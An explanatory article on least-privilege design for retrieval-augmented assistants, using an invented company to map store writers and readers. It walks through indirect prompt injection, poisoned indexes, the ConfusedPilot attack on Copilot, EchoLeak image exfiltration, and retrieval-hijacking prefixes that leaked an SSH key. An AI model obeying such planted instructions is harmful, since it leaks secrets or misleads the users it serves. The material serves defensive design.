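# Least-privilege design for retrieval and indexing in systems built on large language models

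## How documents reach the model, and what least privilege means on the way

A large language model answers from what it learned in training and from the text in its prompt. Its training rarely covers an organisation's internal documents, so organisations that want answers about their own leave policy or customers connect the model to a search system. For each question, the system finds a few relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It depends on programs that can read a large part of the organisation's documents, and those programs also pass the model text from anyone who can write to those documents. Least privilege is a design principle from the 1970s that each component should have only the permissions its task needs, and only for as long as it needs them.

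Tarnbrook, an invented company, has 500 staff and keeps 200,000 documents in four places: a wiki that all staff can edit, a private mailbox for each employee that accepts mail from anyone outside the company, a ticket queue of customer requests that 40 support staff read, and an HR folder of salaries and medical notes that six people can open. One assistant searches all four, and every employee can use it. It can also send mail and edit wiki pages on request.

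### From the wiki page to the answer

Suppose a salesperson edits the wiki page on parental leave. The wiki is the source store, the system that holds the original document, and it checks her login before it accepts the change. A few minutes later a connector, the program that copies documents and their permissions out of a source store, fetches the new version. It runs under a service account, an identity that belongs to a program. So that the index is complete, this account can read every wiki page, mailbox, ticket and HR file, which is more than any one person at Tarnbrook can read.

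A parser then strips the formatting and leaves plain text. White text on a white background, which no visitor to the page would notice, becomes ordinary text. The pipeline cuts the text into chunks, passages of perhaps a few hundred words. Each chunk needs its own copy of the page's permissions because the system now handles it separately from the page. An embedding model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Because the model outputs only numbers, an instruction in the chunk can affect which questions the chunk matches but cannot yet trigger any action, unless the pipeline also calls a language model during indexing, as some do. The index, a searchable store, keeps the chunk, its embedding and metadata such as the author's name.

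The chunk stays there until somebody asks a question. One of the six HR staff wants to know how much parental leave a colleague has left. The retriever, the component that finds matching chunks, converts her question into an embedding too and returns the nearest chunks, say ten, some from the wiki page and some from the HR folder. The application joins its developers' instructions, the question and the ten chunks into one prompt. The model, which has no passwords and doesn't open files itself, produces text in response. The application displays that text as an answer or, if the text is a tool call, runs the function it names, such as sending an email. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes the same sequence for commercial office assistants.

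Each step runs under some identity, and the permissions belong to that identity. At Tarnbrook, on the day of installation, they look like this:

| Step | Runs as | Can read | Can write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source store (wiki) | the editor's own login | wiki pages | wiki pages |
| Connector | service account | all four stores and their permission lists | the indexing queue |
| Parser and chunking | indexing service account | everything in the queue | plain text and chunks |
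| Embedding | indexing service account | every chunk | one embedding per chunk |
| Index | the database's own account | all chunks, embeddings and metadata | its own entries |
| Retriever | service account | the whole index | the list of chunks it returns |
| Prompt | the application's service account | question and returned chunks | the prompt |
| Model | no identity inside the company | the prompt | text |
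| Displayed answer | the user's browser | the model's text | the screen, and web requests for any images in the answer |
| Tool call | delegated identity | what the user may read | mail and wiki pages in the user's name |

A program with a delegated identity acts with the permissions of the user who made the request. Tarnbrook uses delegated identities for tool calls but not for search. Its retriever uses a service account that has access to all 200,000 documents, whoever is asking. The product's purpose requires both reading and writing. As RoyChowdhury and colleagues point out, an assistant needs read permission to search, and write permission once people want it to do work such as correcting the spelling in a document.

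### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) sets out eight principles for protecting data on shared computers. One of them is least privilege, which holds that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges needed for the job. This helps even when there is no attacker, because a program with few permissions does little damage when it goes wrong. When somebody has misused a permission, an auditor also has fewer programs to examine. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, restate the principle for assistants built on language models and stress that if an action needs extra rights, the system should withdraw them as soon as the action is over.

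Least privilege is ordinary engineering for most of the pipeline. The parser does one job, which never requires it to send mail or open a mailbox, so an administrator can write down its permissions once. The retriever and the tools are harder because what they need depends on the request. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells an assistant to comment on one numbered issue in a software project. Within the project, the assistant should have access only to that issue and its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the right permissions change, but by then the assistant has read text from outsiders that could distort any attempt to work out the new ones.

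The standard example of a program failing because it has too many permissions is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, lost its billing records. Its compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, was stored in a directory called SYSX and had permission to write to files there so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions and allowed the write, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

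The compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, but it could not declare which one it was using. Hardy rejected checking file names inside the compiler, because some users have legitimate reasons to send output to SYSX and any list of sensitive files goes out of date. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The compiler would then write debugging output only through a token that the user had supplied.

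A confused deputy is a component with wide permissions that someone without those permissions can trick into using them on their behalf. Tarnbrook's retriever is one, like the compiler. If a salesperson asks what a colleague earns, the nearest chunks come from the HR folder, and the retriever returns them because the service account is allowed to read them. This can happen without hidden text or skill, even when the question is innocent.

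### Instructions hidden in documents

In Hardy's case, the person who ran the program also misdirected it. Retrieval lets a third person misdirect it. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for instructions that an attacker hides in content the model reads while working for someone else. The attacker puts text where a search is likely to find it, and the model reads it when another person's question retrieves it. The paper demonstrated the attack on Bing's chat service and on test applications, and found that instructions on a web page took effect even when visitors could not see them.

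At Tarnbrook, a stranger could email one of the HR staff a message about parental leave that contains an instruction to look up salaries and send them to an outside address. Even if she never opens it, the connector copies it, and when she asks her question about leave, a chunk from the stranger's message may be among the ten that the retriever returns.

Whether the model then follows the instruction is uncertain because of how it processes text. A model receives its prompt as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts what comes next. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases. Attackers once hid commands in database inputs too, but this was solved with a form of query in which the database engine can never interpret the data as a command.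 Current language models have no equivalent. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) explains that models learn to recognise instructions from position, formatting and statistical patterns, while the same mechanism processes every token. It proposes training models on prompts that put each instruction and each piece of data in its own labelled block. That may well lower the failure rate, but a model can depart from a convention it has learned. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly considers delimiters, role labels and written warnings useful practice but not a hard security boundary.

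Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn this into a theorem. Imagine a detector that examines the numbers a model computes internally for a piece of text and guesses whether the text came from a trusted or an untrusted author, when both are equally likely. The lowest error rate that any detector can reach is

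P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two distributions of internal numbers lie, from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they do not overlap at all. At a TV of 0.98, the best possible detector still errs once in a hundred cases. At the model's input some overlap is certain, since a word such as "should" enters as the same list of numbers whoever wrote it. Deeper in the network, where context has altered those numbers, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap and do not prove one. So their preprint gives a good reason to expect no guarantee from the model alone, but it cannot say how often a given model will fail. It also names designs that escape the theorem. One of them is open to anybody who builds on an existing model: a mechanism outside the model that decides which tool calls and which writes may go ahead.

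Measured failure rates have fallen, but not to zero. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to plant instructions in content read by 13 models. Every model obeyed some of the instructions, with success rates ranging from 0.5 per cent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants could see the whole preceding conversation and knew which tool call to aim for, so the rates are an upper bound for attacks of this type and a poor guide to how often such attacks happen in ordinary use. Even at a success rate of 0.5 per cent, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts would have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

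Newer models resist the attacks from that competition better, and some are now fooled by fewer than 1 per cent of them. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had teams of AI agents share notes while searching for wording that would make a model call a tool unrelated to the user's request. Even the most robust models they tested gave way to the strongest attackers. The unrelated calls were harmless, and the Gemini models ran without the protections that Google adds around them, so the result does not directly show that such attacks could steal data. It does show that a model's resistance to known attacks is weak evidence that it will resist new ones.

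### Whose authority a planted instruction uses

An instruction planted in a document can use only the permissions of the component that follows it. Suppose a stranger emails a company an instruction to reveal salaries stored in its HR folder, and the email reaches the company's model. The model cannot open the folder itself, so the salaries enter the prompt only if the retriever is allowed to read them for that request. They leave the company only if a tool or display feature can send them out.

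Suppose the stranger had written to a support agent instead, and Tarnbrook had given its retriever a delegated identity. Even if the model followed the instruction completely, the search for salaries would return nothing from the HR folder, because the support agent has no access to it. Now suppose the target is one of the six HR staff, but the assistant has no tool for sending mail and its window loads nothing from outside. The salaries may appear on her screen, and she is allowed to see them, but the stranger receives no copy. Both limits hold however closely the model follows the instruction. That matters because, as Christodorescu and colleagues explain, a guard that refuses correctly 99 per cent of the time leaves an attacker the remaining 1 per cent to look for. Permissions determine the size of a store's reach, meaning the readers, data and actions that an instruction planted in it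 can affect.

David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and passes on a strict rule that when a model processes text from some party, the model's privileges should drop to that party's. Strangers have no privileges at Tarnbrook, so an assistant that had just read mail from a stranger could not search the HR folder or send anything. The rule is safe, but it would prevent much of what people want an assistant to do, such as answering questions that draw on both a mailbox and an internal document.

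Permissions protect both confidentiality, which concerns who may read information, and integrity, which concerns who may write or change it. Although a retriever only reads, its permissions also affect integrity, because anything it may read can end up in the prompt, including text from anyone who can write to those stores. An instruction to state the wrong number of weeks of leave can work without access to any secret or tool, as long as it is among the ten chunks. RoyChowdhury and colleagues obtained false answers from Microsoft's Copilot using only a shared document.

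The HR employee is allowed to read the HR folder, the wiki and her own mailbox, so searching all three to answer her question breaches no one's confidentiality. But searching more sources lets more people put text in front of the model. The HR folder is open to six people, any of 500 employees can write to the wiki, and anyone who knows her address can send her email.

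## Map who can write to each store and who reads from it

Before a company can limit what a planted instruction achieves, it has to write down who could plant one and whose session would retrieve it. Research on poisoned indexes mostly takes this as given. *ToxicRAG* (2026) tests an attacker who can add one document to the collection for each question he wants answered falsely, but who cannot alter existing documents or interfere with the retriever, the model or the user's question. It does not examine whether any real system grants such write access. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) describes many retrieval systems as searching a fixed collection with known sources and limited write access. That description fits a library of product manuals but not an index of employees' mail.

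Defences that act at this point are also scarce. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 135 works by the stage at which each attack or defence acts. Of the 64 papers on attacks, 42 study planting malicious content before retrieval, but only 4 of the 56 papers on defences deal mainly with protecting the collection itself. A permission map needs no new research, because the company already has the information. It is a table with one row for each store, showing the store's reach by listing who can write to it and who reads from it.

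### Drawing up the map

1. List every store that the retriever can search.
2. For each store, list everyone who can cause text to appear in it.
3. List the people whose sessions retrieve from it. A session is one person's conversation with the assistant.
4. For each of those sessions, list the data it can bring into the prompt and the actions it can take.

One product may need several rows because different people can write to and search its stores. For example, Copilot for Microsoft 365 is an assistant that searches a company's mail and files. According to Microsoft, it indexes each mailbox for its individual user, but indexes shared SharePoint files and data that connectors import from other systems for the whole organisation. An outsider can write to a mailbox, but only its owner's sessions search it. Hundreds of people may write to a SharePoint site, and hundreds may search it.

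Most mistakes are likely to be in the list of writers, because a store's permission list names only the people who may edit it. The permission list of Tarnbrook's ticket queue names 40 support staff, but every customer who files a ticket also adds text to the queue. In *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) count reviews, support tickets and indexed web pages among the legitimate channels open to an attacker, and note that one poisoned document can affect every user whose question retrieves it. Even the HR folder has more writers than the six people who can open it, because it holds medical notes that doctors write and employees hand in. An HR employee checks the visible text before saving the file, but the parser also extracts any hidden text. The doctors and employees therefore belong on the list of writers, although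 none of them can open the folder.

It is safer to keep a writer on the list even if a filter screens everything that person submits, and to note the filter beside the name. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) built such a filter in *TriShieldRAG* and then attacked it. They got all 500 test documents past it by changing only the format of the documents, not the false claims in them.

The identity a retriever runs under determines whose sessions can retrieve from a store. Tarnbrook's retriever uses a service account, so a chunk from a ticket can turn up in any of 500 employees' sessions. According to Microsoft, Copilot returns only what the person asking may open, so an email from a stranger can turn up only in its recipient's sessions. The number of readers can also grow without any permission change. When someone shares a file through an organisation-wide link, Copilot adds the file to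 a colleague's personal index only once that colleague follows the link.

The list of actions should include what the assistant's window does automatically. If the window loads images from the web, it is an exfiltration channel, meaning data can leave the system through it, even when the assistant has no tool for sending mail.

The reach of a store follows from these lists. For a store s, let R(s) be the set of sessions that can retrieve from it. For a session u, let D(u) be the data it can bring into the prompt and A(u) the actions it can take. Then

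reach(s) = { (u, D(u), A(u)) : u in R(s) }

The map has one line for each session. Combining these lines into one list of all readable data and another of all permitted actions can mislead a reviewer. Suppose HR sessions can read salaries but cannot send anything out, and support sessions can send mail but cannot read salaries. The combined lists would include both salaries and outgoing mail, although no session has access to both.

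A store's reach grows when a session that reads from it can also write to another store. If a session that retrieves tickets can edit wiki pages, an instruction in a ticket can make the assistant copy that instruction into the wiki. The reviewer therefore has to add the wiki's reach to the ticket queue's, and repeat this for each store added until nothing new appears. An attacker who can write to several stores has their combined reach.

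### Who might attack, and with what permissions

A threat model describes what an attacker can do at the start and what he wants. For a permission map, it is more useful to sort attackers by their permissions than by their access to the model and their knowledge of its training data and documents. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) uses access and knowledge, and its weakest class, the "Unaware Observer", has neither. A stranger who emails an employee would belong to this class, because the classification leaves out who can write. He can still attack, because poisoning requires only text in the knowledge base and no access to the model's internals, as Mu, Hu and colleagues explain in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026).

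| Attacker | Starting permissions | Likely goal |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider with an inbound channel | can send mail, file tickets or publish a page that a connector copies; cannot question the assistant | secrets, or false answers to employees |
| Employee who can share documents | can write to shared stores and question the assistant | false answers to colleagues, or documents closed to him |
| Another customer on the same index | can add and search his own company's documents in an index that a supplier runs for several companies | another company's documents, or influence on its answers |
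| User of a shared assistant | can ask questions, perhaps without being able to add anything | the contents of documents closed to him |
| Intruder in a connector or the index | holds the connector's credentials, or can change the index directly | a copy of everything, or control over any answer |

*EchoLeak* (2025) analyses an attack on Copilot by an outsider who had no account in the target organisation and could only email one of its employees. When the employee later asked Copilot for sensitive information, the answer included an image whose web address contained that information. The employee's browser sent the information to the attacker when it tried to load the image. A permission map would show a mailbox with one reader, whose Copilot sessions can read her mail and files and load images. The attack depended on all of these entries.

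Whether another customer can write to or read from a company's store depends mainly on how the supplier separates companies' data. If all their chunks are in one index, each labelled by company, the separation depends on the retriever applying the right label to every search. A single search without it can return another company's text, which could expose that company's secrets or put its instructions into the searching company's prompt. Microsoft keeps each customer's organisation-wide index in its own isolated container, where a missing label would do less harm.

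A user of a shared assistant can make it leak documents without planting any in its index. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes questions with two parts. The first part resembles the documents the attacker wants, so that the retriever finds them, and the second tells the model to repeat what it has received. An attacker who does not know what the index contains can use random text from the web as the first part. In a more elaborate version, an AI agent uses each leaked passage to write the next question. At Tarnbrook, a user would only need to ask a plain question to learn a colleague's salary.

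What an intruder gains by compromising a connector depends on what the connector holds. Microsoft describes outside services that receive tokens, which are credentials that let them query the files a user may open. Some of these services fetch files only when someone asks a question, while others copy the files into their own index. In either case, the intruder can use the tokens for as long as they remain valid. If the service keeps an index, the intruder can also read the copied files and may be able to change the copy, including the embeddings. The reviewer should list the intruder as a writer and a reader in every row of the map that the connector serves.

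### Attacks on answers, secrets and actions

An attacker's goal determines which entries in the map they need. Xu and colleagues distinguish attacks on integrity, which produce false output; attacks on availability, which make the system refuse legitimate questions; and attacks on confidentiality, which extract protected text. They add that any of these attacks can escalate into an unsafe action.

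An attacker only needs write access to a store and a session that retrieves from it to produce a false answer. TechRepublic's *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot* reports on outside emails that shape Copilot's summaries, giving fraudulent messages the assistant's authority. Removing the assistant's mail tool would not prevent this. Prevention requires reducing either the number of people who can write to the store or the number of sessions that retrieve what they write.

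An attacker can use planted text to steal secrets only if the session that reads it can also read the secrets and has a way to send them out. Triggering an action such as a payment requires a session with the right tool. A company that blocks the ways out and removes the tools therefore stops the attacks that usually cause the most alarm, but attackers can still use planted text to produce false answers as easily as before.

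### The insider case: Alice, Bob and Eve

RoyChowdhury and colleagues first demonstrated the insider case in 2024, when they attacked Copilot for Microsoft 365 using only shared documents. Their attacker is an employee who can put a file on the company drive and share it, but cannot tamper with anyone else's prompt, the model's weights or the software.

The three characters work for an invented company that sells fleece jackets in a region called Whoville. Alice, the regional sales manager, writes a fourth-quarter report in which revenue rose by 25 to 65 per cent in three districts and the company plans to expand into another. Bob, the executive sales director, asks Copilot about such reports before making decisions. Eve, a saleswoman in Alice's division, wants to damage sales in the region. She writes a report with nearly the same title, in which revenue fell by those percentages and the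 company is closing its operations there, and shares it with Alice and Bob.

Eve's plain false report failed. When Bob asked about jacket sales, Copilot summarised both reports, named both authors and linked to both files. Bob could see that the reports contradicted each other, and RoyChowdhury and colleagues assume this would have made him suspicious.

Eve then added a sentence claiming that her report took precedence over all others and that Copilot should cite no other. Copilot's next answer to Bob mentioned only falling sales and linked only to Eve's report, and Eve had needed no permission to change or hide anything of Alice's. The sentence had the same effect wherever it appeared in the document. According to the researchers, the retriever still found Alice's report and the application still placed it in the prompt, but the model left it out of the answer.

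Bob could still follow the link and find Eve's name. A further sentence asked Copilot to omit the citation for privacy reasons, and this removed the link too. Bob then had to trust an answer without a source or reject all such answers, which would make the assistant much less useful. In another version, Eve labelled her report as confidential, and Copilot refused to answer the question at all, so Alice's genuine report became unavailable as well.

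In the printed transcripts, Copilot's answers combine Alice's revenue figures with Eve's falling percentages. If the transcripts are accurate, Copilot blended two reports while citing one or none. But the transcripts may contain copying errors, since the paper does not mention the mismatch.

The planted text took effect after a delay. To measure it, the researchers filled a SharePoint drive with documents generated from a public question-answering dataset and repeated one question until the answer changed. With 100 genuine documents on the topic and one planted, the sentence claiming precedence took 74 seconds to work. With 500 genuine and 50 planted documents, it took 406 seconds. When Eve, the attacker, could open only half of the 500 genuine documents, the delay with five planted documents rose from 336 to 587 seconds. The paper doesn't explain the slowdown. The attack still worked because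 it depends on what Eve can write and what Bob's session retrieves.

In the deleted-document experiment, Eve shared her false report and later deleted it. Copilot went on using it for a short time, with a link that now led nowhere, so Bob could not open the file to check the claim or see who had written it. The researchers measured how long deleted text continued to shape answers:

| What somebody deleted | Whole document deleted | Text removed, document kept |
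|---|---|---|
| Eve's false information | 42 seconds | 74 seconds |
| Genuine confidential information | 164 seconds | 183 seconds |

Copilot searched a periodically refreshed copy of the files and did not check whether the originals still existed. If somebody shares a confidential file by mistake and withdraws it before anyone opens it, Copilot may already have indexed it and may quote it to a colleague for a few more minutes. An attacker would need good timing or luck to exploit such a short delay. On the map, the index can therefore have different readers from the source store until the next refresh.

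If Bob saves Copilot's answer in his own document, the false figures can remain after Eve deletes her report and the index's copy of it is gone. Later searches then find the figures under Bob's name. This is an example of write-back, the storing of a model's output where a later retrieval can find it.

The paper's worked examples and timings establish that an ordinary employee could do this to Copilot, but it gives no success rate, so how reliably the attack works is unknown. In later surveys, Xu and colleagues classify it as poisoning, and Tran and colleagues classify it as an attack on privacy. Each label covers only part of the study, which includes both an attack on Copilot's answers (Eve's false report) and a leak of secrets (the confidential file).

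On the project's website, RoyChowdhury and colleagues say that the problem also occurs in retrieval systems built on other models. They blame it mainly on badly configured access controls, and concede that a perfect hierarchy of permissions is very hard to build. Bad configuration explains the confidential file shared by mistake, but not Eve's sales report, because a saleswoman in any normal company may write a report and share it with her director. An audit for wrong permissions would have found nothing there, but a permission map would have shown Eve as a writer and Bob as a reader.

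### What is known of later versions of Copilot

These experiments tested Copilot in 2024, and the product has changed since. Microsoft now says it uses classifiers to detect planted instructions at several points, requires users to start or approve actions such as sending mail, and removes unnecessary routes by which data could leave. It also says that a planted instruction can reach only data that the victim has permission to open. In another account, Microsoft says that Copilot ignores compromised instructions in retrieved data once it has detected them. Neither account gives a detection rate, and an instruction that the classifiers miss could still work.

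In October 2025 a security researcher told Microsoft that a shared Word document could still steer Copilot. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* recounts that the victim had the document open and typed only a greeting. Copilot then searched her mail for a particular message and leaked its contents through a preview pane that loaded material from an outside server. Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on 5 March 2026. Like Eve, the attacker started with permission to share a document, but he obtained a secret rather than a false answer.

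The approval rule has also had exceptions. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes an attack on a newer Copilot feature that carries out tasks with the user's permissions. The feature approved some emails and Teams messages automatically, so an attacker could use them to send files out by planting an instruction. A reviewer should therefore fill in the actions for each product, because two assistants named Copilot may have different ones.

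A gap in Copilot's audit log also made attacks harder to trace. When an answer has no citation, an investigator would check the log to see which file Copilot had used. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports that, until Microsoft fixed the problem, a user could get Copilot to draw on a file without the log recording its name.

The timings from 2024 are probably out of date. Microsoft now says Copilot indexes changes to a known document immediately and adds new files on shared SharePoint sites daily, but doesn't say how long deletions take. None of these accounts repeats the experiment with Eve's report, so it is unclear how often a planted sentence would still suppress a genuine document.

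### Tarnbrook's map, before and after

On the day of installation, Tarnbrook has one index for all four stores.

| Store | Who can put text there | Sessions that retrieve from it | Data those sessions can read | What those sessions can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki | 500 staff | 500 | all four stores | send mail, edit wiki pages, load images |
| Mailboxes | anyone who knows an address | 500 | all four stores | send mail, edit wiki pages, load images |
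| Ticket queue | any customer, 40 support staff | 500 | all four stores | send mail, edit wiki pages, load images |
| HR folder | 6 HR staff, and the employees and doctors whose notes they file | 500 | all four stores | send mail, edit wiki pages, load images |

The rows differ only in who can write to each store. Every session can search everything, so a ticket from an unknown customer can reach the same sessions as a memo from the head of HR. Tarnbrook has guarded the HR folder carefully as a source store, but the shared index cancels the benefit.

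Suppose Tarnbrook now moves the tickets into their own index. The 40 support staff search it in a separate window that can search nothing else, and the general assistant searches the other three stores. Both keep the same tools. The entries in bold have changed.

| Store | Who can put text there | Sessions that retrieve from it | Data those sessions can read | What those sessions can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
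| Wiki | 500 staff | 500 | **wiki, mailboxes, HR folder** | send mail, edit wiki pages, load images |
| Mailboxes | anyone who knows an address | 500 | **wiki, mailboxes, HR folder** | send mail, edit wiki pages, load images |
| Ticket queue | any customer, 40 support staff | **40** | **ticket queue** | send mail, edit wiki pages, load images |
| HR folder | 6 HR staff, and the employees and doctors whose notes they file | 500 | **wiki, mailboxes, HR folder** | send mail, edit wiki pages, load images |

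Five of the 16 entries have changed. An instruction in a ticket can now enter the sessions of 40 people instead of 500, and those sessions cannot fetch a salary or a medical note. The instruction can still mislead a support agent or send other customers' tickets to a stranger. Sessions that read the other three stores can no longer fetch tickets. However, a support agent who needs both a ticket and a wiki page now has to search twice.

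The improvement depends on keeping the two searches in separate sessions. If Tarnbrook let support staff query both indexes in one conversation, chunks from a ticket and from the HR folder could enter the same prompt. Those 40 sessions would again reach all four stores, and having two indexes would protect little more than having one.

The table also leaves out indirect routes. The ticket window can still edit wiki pages and send mail to colleagues, and the general assistant searches both the wiki and the mailboxes. An instruction in a ticket could make the assistant in the ticket window copy it into a wiki page or an email, and the general assistant could then retrieve it when another employee asks a question. The attacker would have to succeed twice instead of once, but his text would again reach 500 people's sessions and the HR folder. Tarnbrook can close this automatic route by removing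 the wiki-editing and mail tools from the ticket window. A support agent could still copy the text by hand, much as Bob might save a false answer in his own document.

A simpler way for a customer to get around the separate index is to send an email instead of filing a ticket, because the mailbox row still shows 500 sessions with access to the HR folder. To close this route, Tarnbrook has to change the mailbox row so that each mailbox serves only its owner's sessions, and those sessions find only what the owner may open. A stranger's message could then appear in the same prompt as material from the HR folder only if he had sent it to one of the six people who may open that folder.

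## Judge how much write access an attacker needs

An attacker who can write to a store still needs the search to return the planted text. Tarnbrook's index covers 200,000 documents and its retriever returns ten chunks for each question, so a reviewer might assume that one email from a stranger will almost never be among them. Many security tests can't check this assumption because they leave the search out. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* that some earlier tests put the planted text in the latest email and then had the user ask about the latest email. Others needed the user's question to contain special trigger words.

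### How a retriever ranks chunks

A retriever usually compares embeddings by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers and ignores their length:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The dot product u · v multiplies each number in u by the number in the same position in v and adds up the results. The length |u| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in u. The similarity is 1 for two embeddings that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for two that point in opposite directions. In top-k retrieval, the retriever returns the k chunks that score highest against the question.

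Real embeddings hold hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose a question about parental leave has the embedding (4, 3) and the wiki page on parental leave has (3, 4). Both have length 5, so their similarity is (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 24/25 = 0.96. The other scores are calculated the same way.

| Chunk | Embedding | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Wiki page on parental leave | (3, 4) | 0.96 |
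| Wiki page on sick leave | (5, 12) | 0.86 |
| Canteen menu | (−3, 4) | 0.00 |
| Stranger's email about salaries | (0, 5) | 0.60 |
| The same email with some words about leave added | (12, 5) | 0.97 |

If k is 2, the retriever returns the two wiki pages, and the stranger's original email never reaches the model. The version of the email with added words ranks first, so the retriever no longer returns the page on sick leave.

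The email only had to score above 0.86, the score of the second-best genuine chunk, to enter the results. Tarnbrook could add a million irrelevant documents, such as canteen menus, without making this harder. In general, a planted text enters the results when it is more similar to the question than the k-th best genuine chunk is, so a larger k helps the attacker. At k = 3, even the original email would get in, because it would only have to score higher than the canteen menu.

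### Getting one planted text into the results

Chang and colleagues measured how often a planted text is retrieved from 11 public collections of up to 8.8 million documents. They took 100 questions for each collection, planted one text per question and checked whether it was among the top five results. The text told the model to answer "Yes" whatever the question. On its own, it never reached the top five in any collection.

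The attacker then puts a short prefix in front of the instruction. A program proposes thousands of candidate prefixes, uses the embedding model to measure how close each one brings the text to the question, and builds the next round from the best. The attacker only needs to send text to the embedding model and read the numbers it returns, and doesn't need access to the index or the model's internals. Finding one prefix takes up to 150,000 requests to the model, which cost $0.21 with embedding models sold by OpenAI and Voyage AI, and at most $0.76 with the most expensive one tested.

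With a three-token prefix, the planted text reached the top five for 28 per cent of questions on average. Five tokens raised this to 63 per cent and ten tokens to 94 per cent. At ten tokens, the rate was about 98 per cent or more for eight of the collections. The lowest rate was 74 per cent, for MS MARCO, a collection of web passages, though longer prefixes did better there.

Collection size made no visible difference. The rate was 99.8 per cent in a collection of 5.4 million documents and 97.8 per cent in one of 58,000. Competition from relevant documents mattered more. The fifth-best genuine passage had an average similarity of about 0.82 for MS MARCO questions on which the attack failed and 0.75 for those on which it succeeded. At Tarnbrook, a topic that dozens of wiki pages cover well would be harder to hijack than one with a single page.

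These rates apply to searches that use embeddings alone. Many products also use keyword matching or have a second model re-sort the results. Chang and colleagues did not test the attack against either method, and they acknowledge that either might weaken it. The attack had near-perfect results across eight embedding models, but they compared those models on only one of the 11 collections. The attacker also has to know or guess which embedding model the target uses. Prefixes made for a small Qwen model worked on OpenAI's model for 10 per cent of questions, whereas those made for OpenAI's model averaged 74 per cent across the models tested.

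The finding that plain text never gets through came from text that had nothing to do with the questions. In a separate test, the researchers planted false passages about the subject of each question, with no prefix. These reached the top five for 46 per cent of questions in one collection, 56 per cent in another and 100 per cent in a third. Eve's false sales report in the 2024 experiments on Copilot was also this kind of text. An employee who writes about the right subject may not need a program to get false text retrieved.

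### One email in a mailbox

The same researchers tested complete attacks on a public archive of email from the American energy company Enron. They chose a user with more than 50 sent and received messages and had a language model write ten questions that this person might ask, such as how the company confirms deals with brokers. For each question, they planted one email and then asked an assistant to find and summarise the emails on that subject.

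The assistant was a team of GPT-4o agents, one of which searched the mail while others wrote and ran code. According to the planted email, nobody could read the messages without first running a program. That program sent out a copy of an SSH key, a file that lets its owner log in to other computers. The attack worked best when the email contained both the prefix and the user's question, and the key then left the system in 80 per cent of runs.

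Chang and colleagues assumed an attacker who could send one email and query the embedding model, but could not see any other mail. They also assumed that the attacker knew the question in advance. This second assumption may be less demanding than it sounds, because staff ask many predictable questions and the attacker may not need the exact wording. The agents often reworded the question before searching, and the planted email still came back every time. Prefixes for a thousand guessed questions would cost $210, at $0.21 each, but the attacker would also have to get a thousand emails delivered.

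A cruder method, copying the user's question into the email, did nearly as well at the search stage. The email reached the top five results every time in four of the five tasks the researchers tried. Planted text probably faces less competition in one person's mailbox than in a large public collection, which would make it easier to retrieve.

Results after retrieval varied much more. A single GPT-4o agent with the same kinds of tools ran the program in only 2 to 4 per cent of runs. The researchers suggest that the agent running the code in the team never saw the email and trusted the code because it came from a teammate. Yet in 98 per cent of runs, the single agent obeyed another planted email and sent a suspicious link to all the user's contacts. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones obey planted instructions less often. The 80 per cent is therefore a poor estimate for a current assistant,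 but a newer model alone does not keep the email out of the search results.

### One planted text or five

The PoisonedRAG attack, which Zou, Geng and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, uses several planted texts per question. Part of each text resembles the question so that the retriever finds the text, and the rest supports a false answer. In *CleanBase*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on 2.68 million Wikipedia passages, planting five texts for each of 100 questions. The retriever returned five passages per question.

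An attacker who knew nothing about the retriever had five texts among 2.68 million, or about one in 540,000. Those texts still took 98 per cent of the places in the results, and the model gave the attacker's answer to 88 per cent of the questions. An attacker with full access to the retriever succeeded on 91 per cent.

When planted texts fill all five places, the model receives no genuine passage that might contradict them, but it still does not always give the attacker's answer. In a collection of arguments, planted texts took 80 per cent of the places but produced that answer only 10 per cent of the time.

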